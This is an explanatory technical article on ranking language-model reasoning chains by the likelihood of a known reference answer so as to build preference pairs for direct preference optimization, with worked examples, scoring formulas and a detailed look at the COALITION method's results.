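# Ranking Reasoning Chains by the Likelihood of the Known Answer to Build Preference Data

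## Reasoning chains, known answers and preference pairs

A large language model often writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning chain, before it gives a final answer. Papers also call this text a rationale, a trace or a chain of thought. Chains for the same question differ in quality, so training the model to reason better requires deciding which ones it should learn from. One way is to rank them by the likelihood of the known answer. A program places each chain after the question, computes the probability of the correct final answer given both, and marks the chain that gives the higher probability as the better training example.

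The method addresses a shortage of written reasoning to train on. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce demonstrations, which for reasoning tasks consist of a question, an expert's reasoning and a final answer (*Native Reasoning Models*, 2026). The reasoning takes the most work to obtain because somebody has to write it, whereas final answers come with almost any exam or problem collection. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) discarded the proofs, multiple-choice questions and synthetic problems from one public maths collection and still had 261,440 problems with a reference answer, meaning a known correct final answer. By comparison, in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had about 7,500 training problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word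 problems that includes worked solutions.

Developers can copy reasoning from a stronger model instead. Wang, Li and Lu (2024), in *Self-Training with Direct Preference Optimization Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, object that this is costly and that closed models behave unpredictably. Patnaik, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *It Helps to Take a Second Opinion*, raise a legal objection, since they read OpenAI's terms of use as barring anyone from training other commercial models on GPT outputs.

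The remaining source is the model's own attempts, which are easy to generate in large numbers. Wang and colleagues sampled five chains per question, and Pang and colleagues sampled thirty. Most such collections contain both good and bad chains, and nothing in a chain's text marks it as one or the other, so the developer needs a rule for choosing.

### Scoring a text without writing it

A language model takes the text so far and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Because the picks are random, one question can produce many different reasoning chains.

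The same probabilities also give the probability of a text that already exists. Let $x$ be the question, $z$ a reasoning chain, and $a$ the reference answer, made up of tokens $a_1$ to $a_T$. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one computed with all the earlier text in place. Programs add logarithms rather than multiply small numbers:

$$\log p(a \mid x, z) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(a_t \mid x, z, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

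A log-probability of zero means certainty, and it becomes more negative as the text becomes less likely. The answer likelihood is the probability $p(a \mid x, z)$.

In a GSM8K problem reproduced by Wang and colleagues, James writes a 3-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the task is to find how many pages he writes in a year. The reference answer is 624. A sound chain gets 6 pages per round of letters, doubles that to 12 a week, and multiplies by 52. A faulty chain overlooks "twice a week" and multiplies 6 by 52 to get 312. Both chains are cut just before the final multiplication so that neither contains its own answer. If the model splits 624 into the tokens "6" and "24", it might give them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 after the sound chain, for an answer likelihood of 0.72 and a natural logarithm of about −0.33. After the faulty chain, the probabilities might be 0.2 and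 0.1, for an answer likelihood of 0.02 and a logarithm of about −3.9. These probabilities are invented, but the method depends on differences of this kind.

Scoring existing text takes far less time than generating it. To generate a 500-token chain, the model has to run about 500 times in sequence, since each run needs the token produced by the previous one. When the text already exists, a single run (a forward pass) predicts the next token at every position at once. The program then looks up the probability predicted for the actual next token at each position. *Custom Model Backend*, part of the documentation for the common testing tool lm-evaluation-harness, describes how to do this. The program feeds in the context and the continuation without its last token, since nothing after that token needs predicting, and keeps only the predictions for the continuation. NVIDIA's *Evaluate LLMs Using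 Log-Probabilities* describes the same method for testing models, using one combined text and summing the log-probabilities of only the answer's tokens.

EleutherAI, a research group, points out that a plain sum of this kind causes problems when comparing continuations of very different lengths. This problem does not arise when comparing chains for the same question, because every chain is scored on the same reference answer and the sum always has the same number of terms.

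### Preference pairs and direct preference optimization

A preference pair consists of two responses to one question, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Before chat assistants existed, researchers used such pairs to tune models for tasks such as translation and summarization, because it is often easier to get people to pick the better of two outputs than to get experts to write good ones. Developers usually trained on these comparisons in two stages. They first trained a reward model, a network that scores the quality of a response, to give higher scores to the responses people preferred. They then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

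Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, replaced both stages with a single loss function, a quantity that training tries to make small. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is the training method on which the ranking of chains by answer likelihood builds. For a question $x$ with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_c) - g(y_r)\,]\big)$$

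averaged over all pairs, where $g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of that model as it stood before this stage. The function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The gain $g(y)$ compares how probable a response is now with how probable it was at the start, so a response that was common all along earns no credit for being common.

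The formula follows from the older two-stage objective. For a reward $r(x,y)$, the model that best balances reward against drift from the reference gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta\,g(y)$ plus a term that depends only on the question. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of comparisons, sets the probability that one response beats another to $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards. The question-only term cancels in this difference, so $\beta$ times a response's gain in log-probability over the reference can serve as its reward, and no separate reward model is needed.

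In one training step on the letter problem, the program scores the sound chain and the faulty chain under both the current model and the reference model, which gives four log-probabilities. At the start of training the two models are identical, so both gains are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. The program then adjusts the model's weights in the direction given by the gradient, which raises the log-probability of the sound chain and lowers that of the faulty chain. A factor between 0 and 1 scales this adjustment. It starts at 0.5, shrinks as the model comes to favour the sound chain, and grows towards 1 if the model comes to favour the faulty one. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could make the model degenerate into useless text.

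The coefficient $\beta$ controls how quickly a pair's influence on training fades as the margin grows. Wang and colleagues set it to 0.1. If, after some steps, the sound chain has gained 2 in log-probability over the reference and the faulty chain has lost 3, the margin is 5. Multiplied by 0.1, that becomes 0.5, which lowers the factor only from 0.5 to 0.38, so the pair still has a strong influence. With $\beta$ at 1, the same margin would bring the factor below 0.01, and the pair would have almost none. A large $\beta$ therefore keeps the model close to the reference, while a small one lets it move further away, possibly too far. Lambert warns of over-optimization when $\beta$ is small in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training.

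The procedure uses two probabilities that are easy to confuse. The answer likelihood is the probability of the answer given the question and a chain, and it is used only to label the pair. The DPO loss uses the probability of the response given the question, which is what training changes. The loss takes only the order of the two chains from the labelling step, so a pair with a narrow margin counts the same as one with a wide margin, and a wrong label affects training as strongly as a right one.

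In 2025 and 2026, developers mostly use preference training for reasoning alongside online reinforcement learning, in which the current model keeps generating responses and learns from their scores at once. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the common order as supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the outcome. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained their reasoning model in that order, but they note that most recent reasoning models skip the preference stage. *Ministral 3* (2026) puts an online form of DPO last and removes the reasoning before a reward model compares the responses, so this stage mainly refines the replies. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a recipe that uses reinforcement learning against a reward model instead of offline DPO.

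Lambert concludes that DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one. Experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues are consistent with this, at least when the preference pairs stay fixed. Their starting model solved 47.4% of the problems in a standard maths test. Offline DPO raised this to 53.7%, and DPO with new pairs at every step to 58.7%.

### Four ways to pick the preferred chain

DPO began with human labels, but its loss works the same regardless of who or what decides which response in a pair is preferred. For questions with reference answers, four alternative rules can make that choice.

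An answer check compares a chain's final answer with the reference answer. The sound chain, which ends in 624, becomes the chosen response, and the faulty one, which ends in 312, becomes the rejected response. Pang and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Lanchantin and colleagues all built their pairs this way. Lanchantin and colleagues drew one chain at random from the correct ones and one from the incorrect ones, and skipped any question on which all the chains were right or all were wrong.

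Majority voting, also called self-consistency, treats the most frequent final answer among the sampled chains as correct, so it needs no reference answer. If three of five chains wrongly end in 312 and two end in 624, voting labels the faulty chains as correct. Pang and colleagues used voting only when testing their finished model, with 32 samples per question, but it can also label training pairs.

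A reward model scores the quality of a response or of each step in it, and a model judge is a language model prompted to rate or compare responses. Either might give the sound chain 0.8 and the faulty chain 0.3 without access to the number 624. For open-ended chat requests, which have no single right answer, Lanchantin and colleagues paired the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest. The judge in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage returns a score between 0 and 1, and for some tasks its prompt includes a reference answer.

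Ranking by answer likelihood orders chains by the probability that a model, called the scorer, assigns to the reference answer after each chain. The scorer need not be the model being trained. With the invented figures above, the sound chain ranks higher because the reference answer has a probability of 0.72 after it and 0.02 after the other chain. Patnaik and colleagues label their pairs this way. Because the score is graded, it can also order two chains that both end in 624, or two that both end in a wrong answer, where an answer check returns a tie.

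## How the answer likelihood is defined and computed

A sampled chain normally comes with its own answer, which may be wrong. To compute $p(a \mid x, z)$, a program has to replace that answer with the reference answer.

*GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) describes how to compute the likelihood for a model that writes its final answer inside the LaTeX command `\boxed{}`, as maths models usually do. The program treats everything before the box as the reasoning chain. It replaces the contents of the box with the reference answer, feeds the edited text back to the model, and adds up the log-probabilities of the reference answer's tokens. In the letter problem, the faulty chain would end in `\boxed{312}`. The program changes this to `\boxed{624}` and looks up the probability of "6" after the opening brace and of "24" after "6". Researchers call this teacher forcing, because the model predicts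 each answer token from the correct earlier ones, even if it would have written something else.

Markers other than a box can also be used. In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) have the model put its answer between a pair of tags, and they swap the text between the tags. Patnaik and colleagues use a separate prompt format for scoring. Before scoring any chains, they fine-tune the scorer on this format to produce the answer from a question and a chain. They also train it to answer from the question alone, as a no-chain baseline requires.

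The position of the cut affects what the score measures. Many chains state their result shortly before they box it, so a cut at the box leaves the result in the preceding text. The model will probably give 624 almost no probability if that text reads "6 × 52 = 312", but a probability close to 1 if it reads "12 × 52 = 624", so the score largely repeats the answer check. The score shows finer differences when the cut comes before the result, as in the earlier version of the letter problem, or when the answer is at least a sentence long and the chain does not determine every word of it.

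A sum over the answer's tokens also doesn't measure whether the model would have stopped there. If the reference answer is 6, a chain leading to 624 would make the token "6" very likely, so it would score well despite reaching the wrong answer. Including the closing brace or tag in the sum prevents this.

When the end of the answer is included, the answer likelihood is the chance that the model, sampling an answer after this chain, would produce exactly the reference answer. At a likelihood of 0.72, about 72 of every 100 sampled answers would match. The program computes the likelihood without sampling any answers. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) uses this interpretation to connect the likelihood with the answer check.

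However, the likelihood counts only the exact wording of the reference answer. *JET* (2026), which scores candidate answers by their likelihood, notes that such scores depend on an answer's wording and do not add up the probabilities of alternative phrasings. If the reference answer is 1/2 and a chain works in decimals, the model may give 0.5 a high probability and 1/2 a low one. Chains that use the reference answer's notation therefore have an advantage.

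### The chain's own likelihood and the model's confidence

Some methods score the chain's own text instead of the reference answer. Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025), in *GFRIEND*, train a model to judge which of two responses is better. They sample several reasoning chains for each judgment and compute the perplexity of each chain. For a chain of $n$ tokens $z_1$ to $z_n$, this is

$$\text{PPL}(z) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(z_i \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_{i-1})\Big)$$

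Perplexity is 1 if the model gave every token in a text a probability of 1, and 2 if it gave every token a probability of one half. Zhao and colleagues convert perplexity (PPL) to a score of $\exp(-\text{PPL}/\tau)$, where $\tau$ sets the scale, so chains with lower perplexity score higher.

This formula doesn't include the reference answer, so a chain can score well and still be wrong. "Multiply 6 by 52 to get 312" is predictable text in a maths solution whether or not it is the right step. Zhao and colleagues therefore check correctness separately by comparing each chain's verdict with the human preference label. A high-scoring chain becomes a "strong accept" if its verdict is right and a "strong reject" if the verdict is wrong. The label determines which chain in a pair is chosen, and perplexity only affects how heavily the pair counts in training. When chains are ranked by answer likelihood,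 the score itself determines which one is chosen.

The answer likelihood also differs from the model's confidence in the chain's own final answer $\hat{a}$, which is $p(\hat{a} \mid x, z)$. After the faulty letter chain, the model might give 312 a probability of 0.95 and 624 a probability of 0.02. Ranking by confidence would put this chain above the sound one, after which the model gives 624 a probability of 0.72. The two measures are the same only when the chain's own answer is the reference answer.

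In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of training signals, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) put confidence and answer likelihood in separate classes for this reason. They point out that a probable output is not necessarily correct, and that training on certainty alone can eventually produce overconfidence and worse reasoning. Answer likelihood is measured on a fixed reference answer that comes from outside the model.

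### Formulas and the order they produce

Published methods turn the answer's token probabilities into a score in several ways. Let $p_t$ be the probability of the $t$-th of the $T$ answer tokens, and $n$ the number of tokens in the reasoning chain. The subscript 0 marks a value computed without a chain.

| Score | Formula | Order of chains for one question |
|---|---|---|
| Product | $L = \prod_t p_t$ | The standard for comparison |
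| Log | $\ell = \sum_t \log p_t$ | Same as the product |
| Length-normalised log | $\ell / T$ | Same as the product |
| Gain over the no-chain baseline | $L - L_0$ or $\ell - \ell_0$ | Same as the product |
| Mean token probability | $M = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t$ | Can differ |
| Perplexity with a chain-length divisor (lower is better) | $\exp\big(-\ell / (T \cdot N(n))\big)$, with $N(n) = \max(1, 1 + \log n)$ | Can differ |

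The first four scores always agree because $T$, $L_0$ and $\ell_0$ depend on the question and its reference answer, and so are the same for every chain. A logarithm rises whenever its argument rises. Dividing every score by the same positive number, or subtracting the same number from each, cannot move one chain past another. For any two chains $z$ and $z'$,

$$L(z) > L(z') \iff \ell(z) > \ell(z') \iff \frac{\ell(z)}{T} > \frac{\ell(z')}{T} \iff \ell(z) - \ell_0 > \ell(z') - \ell_0$$

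Programs still have a practical reason to use the log. If a 200-token answer has a probability of 0.5 at each token, the product is about $6 \times 10^{-61}$, which is too small for the standard 32-bit number format. The program would store this product and those for all the other chains as zero, so it could not rank them.

Length normalisation matters only when likelihoods are compared or combined across questions. *LUMOS* (2026) uses $\exp(\ell/T)$, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, because it averages answer probabilities over a whole dataset. Kwiatkowski and colleagues similarly note that, in training, dividing by $T$ changes how much weight each question receives.

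#### The gain over the no-chain baseline

Subtracting the baseline does not change the order of the chains, but it shows whether the answer is more likely with a chain than without it. Suppose 624 has a probability of 0.05 given the question alone. The sound chain then has a gain of 0.67, and the faulty chain has a gain of −0.03, so 624 is less likely with the faulty chain than without it. A ranking would still put one chain first even if every sampled chain had a negative gain. Yang and colleagues caution that the subtraction does not establish that a chain with a positive gain caused the rise.

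The gain can also be expressed as a ratio. VR-CLI, a story-writing method in the same survey, measures the percentage by which a plan lowers the perplexity of the real next chapter. *NOVER* (2025), an online reinforcement learning method for free-form tasks, proves that a relative gain of this kind has no benefit in its own training over using the perplexity $P$ directly. The baseline perplexity $P_0$ is the same for every chain in a group, so the relative gain $(P - P_0)/P_0$ is $P$ divided by a constant, minus 1. The training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels both constants.

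Yu and colleagues subtract a baseline from the mean token probability and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping can create ties between chains but cannot reverse their order. With a baseline of 0.30, for example, chains with means of 0.25 and 0.05 both receive zero. In their experiments, leaving out both the subtraction and the clipping lowered accuracy by 2.7 points on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, and by 2.4 points on Minerva, a maths test. They also train with GRPO by default, so by the argument in *NOVER*, the subtraction alone should have had no effect. The drop therefore probably came from removing the clipping or from variation between runs.

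#### Scores that can change the order

The mean token probability can reverse a ranking as soon as the answer has two tokens. Suppose the answer tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 after chain A, and 0.68 and 0.68 after chain B:

- The products are 0.45 for chain A and 0.46 for chain B, so chain B ranks higher.
- The means are 0.70 for chain A and 0.68 for chain B, so chain A ranks higher.

For a given mean, the product of the token probabilities is largest when they are equal and falls as they spread apart. For a one-token answer, the product and the mean are equal.

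*NOVER* uses the perplexity of the reference answer, but with an extra divisor $N(n)$ that grows with the length of the chain. The stated purpose is to reduce a length bias in perplexity. Take a two-token answer and two chains, using natural logarithms:

- After a 100-token chain, the answer has a log-likelihood of −0.80. The divisor is $1 + \log 100 \approx 5.61$, and the score is $\exp(0.80 / 11.21) \approx 1.074$.
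- After a 1,000-token chain, the answer has a log-likelihood of −0.90. The divisor is $1 + \log 1000 \approx 7.91$, and the score is $\exp(0.90 / 15.82) \approx 1.059$.

Lower perplexity is better, so the 1,000-token chain ranks higher, even though the reference answer has a probability of 0.41 after it and 0.45 after the 100-token chain. It would continue to rank higher until the answer's probability after it fell to about 0.32. The formula therefore favors long chains considerably. To offset this, the method adds a separate efficiency reward for chains that are both shorter and lower in perplexity than others. Neither chain in the example would receive this reward when compared with the other, because the shorter one has higher perplexity.

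The divisor also makes the scores look closer together than the underlying likelihoods. For a question about how the body removes cholesterol, *NOVER* reports scores of 1.406 for a better response and 1.516 for a worse one. If both chains were 500 tokens long, the ordinary perplexities of the reference answer would be about 12 and 20. The method discards these distances by replacing the scores with ranks, because the size of the improvements varied so much between questions that training became unstable. For tasks with an objectively correct answer, it can give a reward of 1 to the best chain and 0 to the rest. A change in order therefore directly affects training, as it does in a preference pair.

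Other adjustments can also change how chains rank. For multiple-choice questions, a program can divide the likelihood of the correct option by the total likelihood of all the options, as *JET* does for a supplied set of candidate answers. If one chain gives the correct option 0.06 and the only other option 0.02, its normalised score is 0.75. A chain that gives both options 0.10 has a higher raw likelihood for the correct option, but its normalised score is 0.50. Direct Reasoning Optimization, another method that Yang and colleagues survey, gives more weight to the answer tokens whose probabilities vary most between chains. This can also reverse the order of two chains if the lower-ranked one does better on the heavily weighted tokens.

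### The case for averaging token probabilities

Yu and colleagues use the mean of the token probabilities instead of their product because a single unlikely token can dominate the product. In their example, changing the token probabilities from (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) to (0.05, 0.7, 0.9) multiplies the product by five but raises the mean only from 0.54 to 0.55. They attribute such differences to minor variations such as synonyms, and note that longer reference answers are more likely to contain at least one improbable token.

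In their example, the choice of formula affects only the gap between the scores, since both formulas rank the second set of probabilities higher. When a chain uses a synonym, the choice can also change the order. Suppose the chain used a synonym for the first word of a three-word reference answer. The model gives the reference word a probability of 0.05, then gives each of the other two words 0.9 once the first is in place. The product is 0.04 and the mean is 0.62. After a vaguer chain, all three words have a probability of 0.4, so the product is 0.06 and the mean is 0.40. The vaguer chain therefore ranks first by product but second by mean.

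The same tolerance is a weakness when the answer is a number. If a chain leads to a long number with only its last part wrong, the probabilities of the correct answer's tokens might be 0.95, 0.95 and 0.02, for a mean of 0.64. A chain that gives each of those tokens a probability of 0.6 has a mean of 0.60 and ranks lower, although the correct number is about twelve times as likely after it. Yu and colleagues count credit for partly correct answers as an advantage, but the formula cannot distinguish a synonym from a wrong digit when both produce one low probability among high ones. The mean therefore seems better suited to answers in words, and the product to short exact answers.

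Yu and colleagues tested how well the two scores rank responses. They sampled eight responses per question, had people mark each one correct or incorrect, and kept 50 maths questions and 50 general ones that had both kinds. They measured AUC, the chance that a correct response scores above an incorrect one. The mean had a higher AUC than the likelihood on both sets. This is the most relevant evidence for building preference pairs, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, but 100 questions is a small sample.

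Their training experiment produced a much larger difference. With the mean as the reward, the model reached 55.4% on TheoremQA and 56.5% on Minerva. With the likelihood, it reached 33.5% and 34.2%, below its scores of 41.4% and 37.6% before training. Long reference answers are a plausible cause. VeriFree, a related method that also uses the likelihood, excludes questions whose answers exceed seven tokens, and it improved on the starting model in the same comparison.

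More recent results from Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that the choice matters less. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on two maths datasets, using the product, the log, the length-normalised log and the mean as rewards. When the models chose the most likely token at each step, the four rewards gave accuracies within 1.7 points of each other for every pairing of model and dataset. The mean came first for one model and last on one of the two datasets for the other. When the models sampled their answers, the product did better than both the log and the mean in all four pairings.

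The product failed only on long answers such as proofs. For one model, the average log-probability per token of the reference proofs was −1.287 before training. After training, it was −1.286 with the product, −1.112 with the log and −1.116 with the mean. The product and the log order chains identically, so the failure comes from the size of the product's rewards, which are so close to zero for long answers that the model has almost nothing to learn from.

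This problem does not affect DPO pairs as long as the program works with logarithms, because the pairs depend only on how the chains are ranked. The large training gap that Yu and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence that the mean would produce better pairs. Their AUC test and the argument about synonyms are stronger evidence, though the synonym argument applies mainly to answers in words.

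### Computing cost and the choice of scorer

Scoring the chains takes much less time than generating them. *NOVER* reports that scoring took about 5% of total training time on two H100 processors, with responses of up to 2,048 tokens, and that generating the responses took most of the rest. Scoring chains for preference data requires one forward pass per chain, plus one short pass per question if the program also computes the no-chain baseline.

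The scorer can be a frozen model, the model in training, or a separate one. Patnaik and colleagues use a frozen scorer, so a given chain always receives the same score even though the models that write the chains change between rounds. Piao and Park, like Yu and colleagues, use the current version of the model in training, which avoids keeping a second model and measures how useful a chain is to the model that will use it.

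A drawback of using the current model is that a chain's score can rise during training without any change in its text. This can happen because the training rule that Kwiatkowski and colleagues derive for the log score makes high-scoring chains more likely and also directly raises the probability of the reference answer after whatever chain the model has written. The scores do not change within a round of offline preference training if the program labels all the pairs before it updates the model.

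As a compromise, *NOVER* starts its scorer as a copy of the model in training and, every 100 steps, replaces the scorer's weights with a blend of 90% old scorer and 10% current model. After 1,000 steps, the original weights still make up about 35% of the mix. The scorer and the current model share a base model and differ only in small add-on layers, about 0.4% of the full parameters, so switching between them takes little compute.

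The paper argues that a frozen scorer becomes mismatched with the model it scores as that model changes. In runs without regular updates to the scorer, the chains either grew into long, garbled text or shrank to almost nothing. The updates made this much rarer but did not eliminate it, and fully stable training also required the efficiency reward and a rule that gave badly formatted responses no credit. These were long online runs, in which the model had many chances to exploit the scorer's errors, so they are weaker evidence about a fixed set of pairs.

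The paper also rejects the objection that a model cannot fairly score its own chains, because the reference answer comes from outside the model. This argument is only partly convincing, because the model still determines how much each chain raises the answer's probability. It may assign the answer a higher probability after a chain that resembles its own usual reasoning than after an equally sound alternative.

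A separate scorer avoids that overlap, and it can be small. In the AUC test, Yu and colleagues scored responses written by a different, publicly released model. A scorer with half a billion parameters separated correct from incorrect responses better than a verifier model trained to do so. Larger scorers did better on the general questions but hardly improved on the maths questions, where the smallest scorer already did well.

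## From scores to training pairs: selective rationale optimisation

Once every chain has a score, a developer still has to decide which two chains to pair and which questions to leave out. The most detailed published procedure for doing this with answer likelihood is COALITION, which Patnaik and colleagues at Adobe presented at ICLR 2025. They call its training stage selective rationale optimisation. COALITION is designed for small language models, with fewer than about 13 billion parameters.

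When a small model samples several chains for a question, or revises its own chain, it tends to repeat the same line of reasoning. Two chains that share an error make a poor preference pair, so COALITION takes its chains from two variants of one model, trained on different data.

### Building the pairs

The preparation uses 180,000 general instruction examples, 140,000 of which include written reasoning. Training the base model on all the examples produces the scorer, and training it on each of two random halves produces the two variants. All three learn to write and improve chains as well as to answer questions. The method therefore needs written reasoning, but not for the task the developer wants to improve.

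For that task, questions and reference answers are enough. The program assigns half of the questions to each variant and takes these steps for each question:

1. Both variants write a chain.
2. Both variants revise both chains, which produces four revised chains.
3. The frozen scorer computes the answer likelihood after each chain.
4. The two original chains form a "generate" pair. The two revisions of the chain written by the variant in training form a "refine" pair. In both pairs, the chain with the higher likelihood is the chosen one.
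5. The program discards a pair unless its chosen chain beats the no-chain baseline.

Each variant then trains on its own pairs for ten epochs of DPO, with $\beta$ at 0.1. The procedure runs twice. In the second round, the updated variants generate new chains, and each variant's first-round version serves as its reference model.

Each pair contains one text from each variant, so DPO often trains a variant to give higher probability to a chain the other wrote. The variants can therefore learn from each other, while their separate sets of questions help keep them different.

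A GSM8K test problem that Patnaik and colleagues reproduce shows how the chains can differ. Sylvie earns \$600 a month and has just completed five years at her company. Employees who have stayed that long get a yearly raise of 10% of their initial salary, and the task is to find her annual salary after three more years. One variant wrongly adds \$600 a year and gets \$2,400. The other correctly gets a monthly salary of \$780 but does not convert it to an annual one. An answer check would mark both chains wrong, but the answer likelihood could still separate them, because the second chain only needs to multiply 780 by 12 to reach the reference answer of 9,360.

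The variant that wrote the second chain revised it and got \$9,072. The other variant's revision reached the correct total, \$9,360, but its reasoning is partly wrong because it counts one raise at the five-year mark and only two in the following three years. Neither an answer check nor the likelihood of 9,360 would reveal this error.

#### How many pairs survive the filter

The comparison with the no-chain baseline removes most of the data. On GSM8K, each variant had about 3,750 questions, and 1,317 generate pairs (35%) remained in the first round. The share was between 35% and 38% on all five datasets. So for nearly two thirds of the questions, neither of the two chains made the reference answer more likely than it was without a chain.

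In the second round, 40% to 44% of the generate pairs survived. Since the scorer had not changed, the new chains were more useful by its measure. But the variants had just trained on those questions, so the rise doesn't show that they would write better chains for new questions. Refine pairs survived more often in both rounds, and on GSM8K their number rose from 1,626 to 1,724.

#### Choosing a variant without the answer

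At test time there is no reference answer, so COALITION cannot score the chains. Instead, it uses a small classifier, the controller, to predict from the question which variant would write the better chain. The controller then reads that chain and predicts which variant would revise it better. It learns to make both predictions from the winners of the training pairs. For 65% to 75% of test questions, it assigned the revision to the variant that had not written the chain.

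### Accuracy with the resulting chains

Patnaik and colleagues had each variant write a chain, then gave the question and the chain to a model not used in the training, the standard instruction-following version of Meta's open model Llama3-8B, to answer. Besides GSM8K, they used four multiple-choice datasets. The model must choose which of two nouns fits a blank in WinoGrande, which of two methods would physically work in PIQA, and how a scene continues in HellaSwag. CSQA tests common sense. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

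| Chain given to Llama3-8B | GSM8K | WinoGrande | PIQA | HellaSwag | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.89 | 71.98 | 78.51 | 57.69 | 76.17 |
| From a chain-of-thought prompt | 62.39 | 60.17 | 68.48 | 45.33 | 65.28 |
| Written and revised by the instruction-tuned model, before any DPO | 76.18 | 70.41 | 78.77 | 56.10 | 76.31 |
| From Self-Refine, a prompting method | 77.26 | 72.81 | 79.49 | 60.48 | 78.22 |
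| From one COALITION variant, unrevised | 77.26 | 75.10 | 80.11 | 59.22 | 78.47 |
| Revised by the same variant | 77.35 | 74.91 | 79.86 | 59.89 | 79.35 |
| Revised by the other variant | 79.94 | 75.52 | 81.31 | 61.21 | 80.16 |
| Full COALITION, with the controller | 81.06 | 77.13 | 83.26 | 63.23 | 82.06 |

The full COALITION method raises accuracy by 4.8 to 5.9 points over answering without a chain. Patnaik and colleagues compare it mainly with SPIN, which they call the best baseline. SPIN uses DPO to make a model prefer existing written solutions to its own. But Self-Refine, in which one model criticises and rewrites its own chain without training, did better than SPIN on all five datasets. COALITION beats Self-Refine by 2.8 to 4.3 points.

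The low scores for chain-of-thought prompting are odd, because models normally do better on word problems when they reason first. The model probably wrote some steps of its own when given no chain. If so, the first row compares COALITION's chains with the model's ordinary reasoning, and a poor chain from another source could easily make its answers worse.

Only part of the gain comes from the preference pairs. The closest comparison is between a model before DPO and one after, each writing and revising a chain alone. The difference is 1.2 points on GSM8K, 4.5 on WinoGrande, 1.1 on PIQA, 3.8 on HellaSwag and 3.0 on CSQA. This comparison is imperfect because the variant learned from only half of the instruction data. On GSM8K, letting the other variant revise the chain adds 2.6 points, and the controller adds another 1.1. Much of COALITION's accuracy on maths therefore comes from combining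 two models at test time, which also takes more computing than answering directly.

Patnaik and colleagues tested the method on six models, with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters, and five datasets. It improved every model's accuracy on every dataset, by 0.9 to 6.8 points. Adding a third variant to the Llama3 system raised its accuracy by another 2.1 points on average.

In a separate experiment, they built the pairs from general questions instead of each task's training questions. Accuracy again rose for every model on all ten benchmarks they used. For Llama3-8B on GSM8K, it rose from 50.11% to 78.85%, but the starting figure is far below the 75.89% in the main results. They do not explain the difference. They may have measured the base model in one case and the instruction-following version in the other, which would make the gain look much larger than it is.

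### The contribution of each component

Patnaik and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see how accuracy changed. In some versions, they prompted the instruction-tuned model to rate the chains instead of using the answer likelihood. In the single-model versions, they randomly sampled the chains from one model.

| Version | GSM8K | WinoGrande | PIQA | HellaSwag | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
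| Full COALITION | 81.06 | 77.13 | 83.26 | 63.23 | 82.06 |
| Judge instead of likelihood | 78.24 | 75.69 | 80.14 | 60.21 | 77.49 |
| No filter | 75.46 | 72.28 | 76.92 | 58.55 | 77.43 |
| Judge instead of likelihood, no filter | 73.19 | 71.37 | 76.16 | 56.92 | 77.01 |
| Single model | 71.74 | 69.28 | 76.15 | 54.22 | 75.22 |
| Single model, judge, no filter | 72.16 | 68.15 | 75.22 | 55.39 | 76.15 |

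Average accuracy across the datasets falls by 3.0 points when the judge ranks the chains, 5.2 without the filter and 8.0 with a single model. The ranking rule therefore matters least of the three.

The comparison with the judge is also indirect, because that version still uses answer likelihood in its filter. The filter compares the judge's preferred chain with the no-chain baseline, which keeps many of the judge's worst choices out of training. The two versions without a filter give a cleaner comparison, in which ranking by likelihood beats the judge by 2.3 points on GSM8K and by 1.2 points on average. The judge is also weak, with only 8 billion parameters.

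Differences of this size are hard to interpret because Patnaik and colleagues report no error bars or repeated training runs. GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions, so an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 1.1 points from the choice of questions alone. The 2.8-point loss with the judge on GSM8K could be due to chance, but only barely. The difference is in the same direction on all five datasets, which makes chance less likely but doesn't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

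The filter's large effect is the better evidence for scoring chains by answer likelihood. Variants without it trained on every question and did worse, so the smaller set of pairs was more useful than the full set. The filter keeps DPO from reinforcing a chosen chain that makes the correct answer less likely than it would be with no chain.

#### The single-model result

The single-model version is closest to the basic method, in which one model samples several chains and the answer likelihood ranks them. On all five datasets, it was less accurate than Llama3-8B without a chain. It was also less accurate than the instruction-tuned model before DPO, which suggests that training on these pairs made the chains worse. On three datasets, including GSM8K, it did slightly worse than the version that also dropped the likelihood and the filter.

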